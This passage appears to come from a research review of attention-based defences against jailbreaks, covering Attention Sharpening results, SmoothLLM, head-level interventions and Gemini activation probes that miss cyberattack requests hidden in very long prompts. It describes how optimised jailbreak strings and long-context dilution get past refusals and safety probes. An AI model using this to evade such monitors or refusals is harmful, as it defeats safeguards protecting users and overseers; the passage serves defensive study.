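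Sharpening also applies to the selected heads at every token, not only the decision token, so it could help carry information from the passage to later tokens. That might explain why its gains look larger than the 6.4 points of recall gained by multiplying the decision token's attention to the passage by 8, although the two experiments used different measures and settings. But sharpening could equally concentrate attention on the template and help a model follow its output format. Measuring attention to the passage after sharpening, separately for inputs that always produced valid outputs, would show how much of the gain comes from increased attention to the passage, as dilution predicts.

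### Sharpening attention in chat models

Hu and colleagues proposed a similar defence for chat models, called Attention Sharpening, in July 2025. It lowers the temperature for attention within the user's prompt while keeping the prompt's total share of attention the same. They tested it on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defence is 100%. For each model, they chose a temperature that balanced safety against answer quality. They measured quality as the percentage of 805 ordinary requests on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

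| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answer quality without | Answer quality with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but reduced answer quality. In a separate test, where the attacker optimised a new string against each defended model, average attack success was 42% at a temperature of 1, 34% at 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the reduction was in the more vulnerable models. Over the same range, success against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 63% to 11%, but success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 11% to 9%.

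Hu and colleagues suggest two ways sharpening could stop an attack. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, so that the model recognizes it and refuses. Or attention may concentrate on the attack's own text, leaving even less for the request, so that the model loses track of the request and fails to give a relevant harmful answer.

A fall in attack success therefore isn't enough to confirm that restoring attention restores refusal. Sharpening favours whatever an attention head already scores highest, so the second route is plausible for optimised strings, which attract a lot of attention. Hu and colleagues report how two earlier defences changed attention to the request, but not how sharpening changed it. It would help to measure that and to count refusals separately from irrelevant replies.

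Another difficulty is that every test prompt had succeeded against the undefended model, and some depended on a finely tuned string, so almost any disturbance might make some of them fail. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, cut average attack success to 29%, compared with 51% for Attention Sharpening, but lowered answer quality from 83.2% to 66.1%.

Other defences also act on attention heads. *DeTAM* shifts attention towards the user's core intention in heads that respond differently to successful and failed attacks. *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* moves the internal representations of influential heads towards those seen when the model refuses, which cut average attack success in Llama-2-7b-chat from 39.3% to 1.1%. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales the output of 20% of heads without changing its direction. The last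 two methods can succeed without giving the request more attention, so a defence that works through attention heads isn't necessarily restoring lost attention.

An instruction is sometimes enough to restore detection. When Chu and colleagues told models to check a hateful text for safety before translating it, harmful responses fell below 5% in five of the six models, and from 100% to 27.7% in the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could identify the harm but often didn't while translating, which is closer to distraction. Dilution didn't cause the original failures, because the texts had no filler around them.

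### Recovering the signal from the whole input

Probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash allow a cleaner comparison than chunking because the input stays whole and the model's activations stay the same. Kramár and colleagues changed only how a probe combines information from the tokens. They tested the probes on very long prompts, mostly code, that contained requests for help with cyberattacks, and on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Unless stated otherwise, they trained the probes on short prompts.

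| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token, in a probe trained with softmax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Softmax-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain and softmax-weighted averages missed most attacks, even though the activations contained enough information to detect nearly all of them. Taking the highest-scoring token restored detection but also flagged many harmless prompts, for the same reason that chunking does. Short windows avoided most of those false alarms because one stray token has less influence on the score.

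The probe does the averaging, so the experiment doesn't establish that Gemini's own attention loses the signal. Softmax also doesn't make the loss inevitable. In the last row, a softmax-weighted probe trained on long prompts caught almost every attack, although this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.
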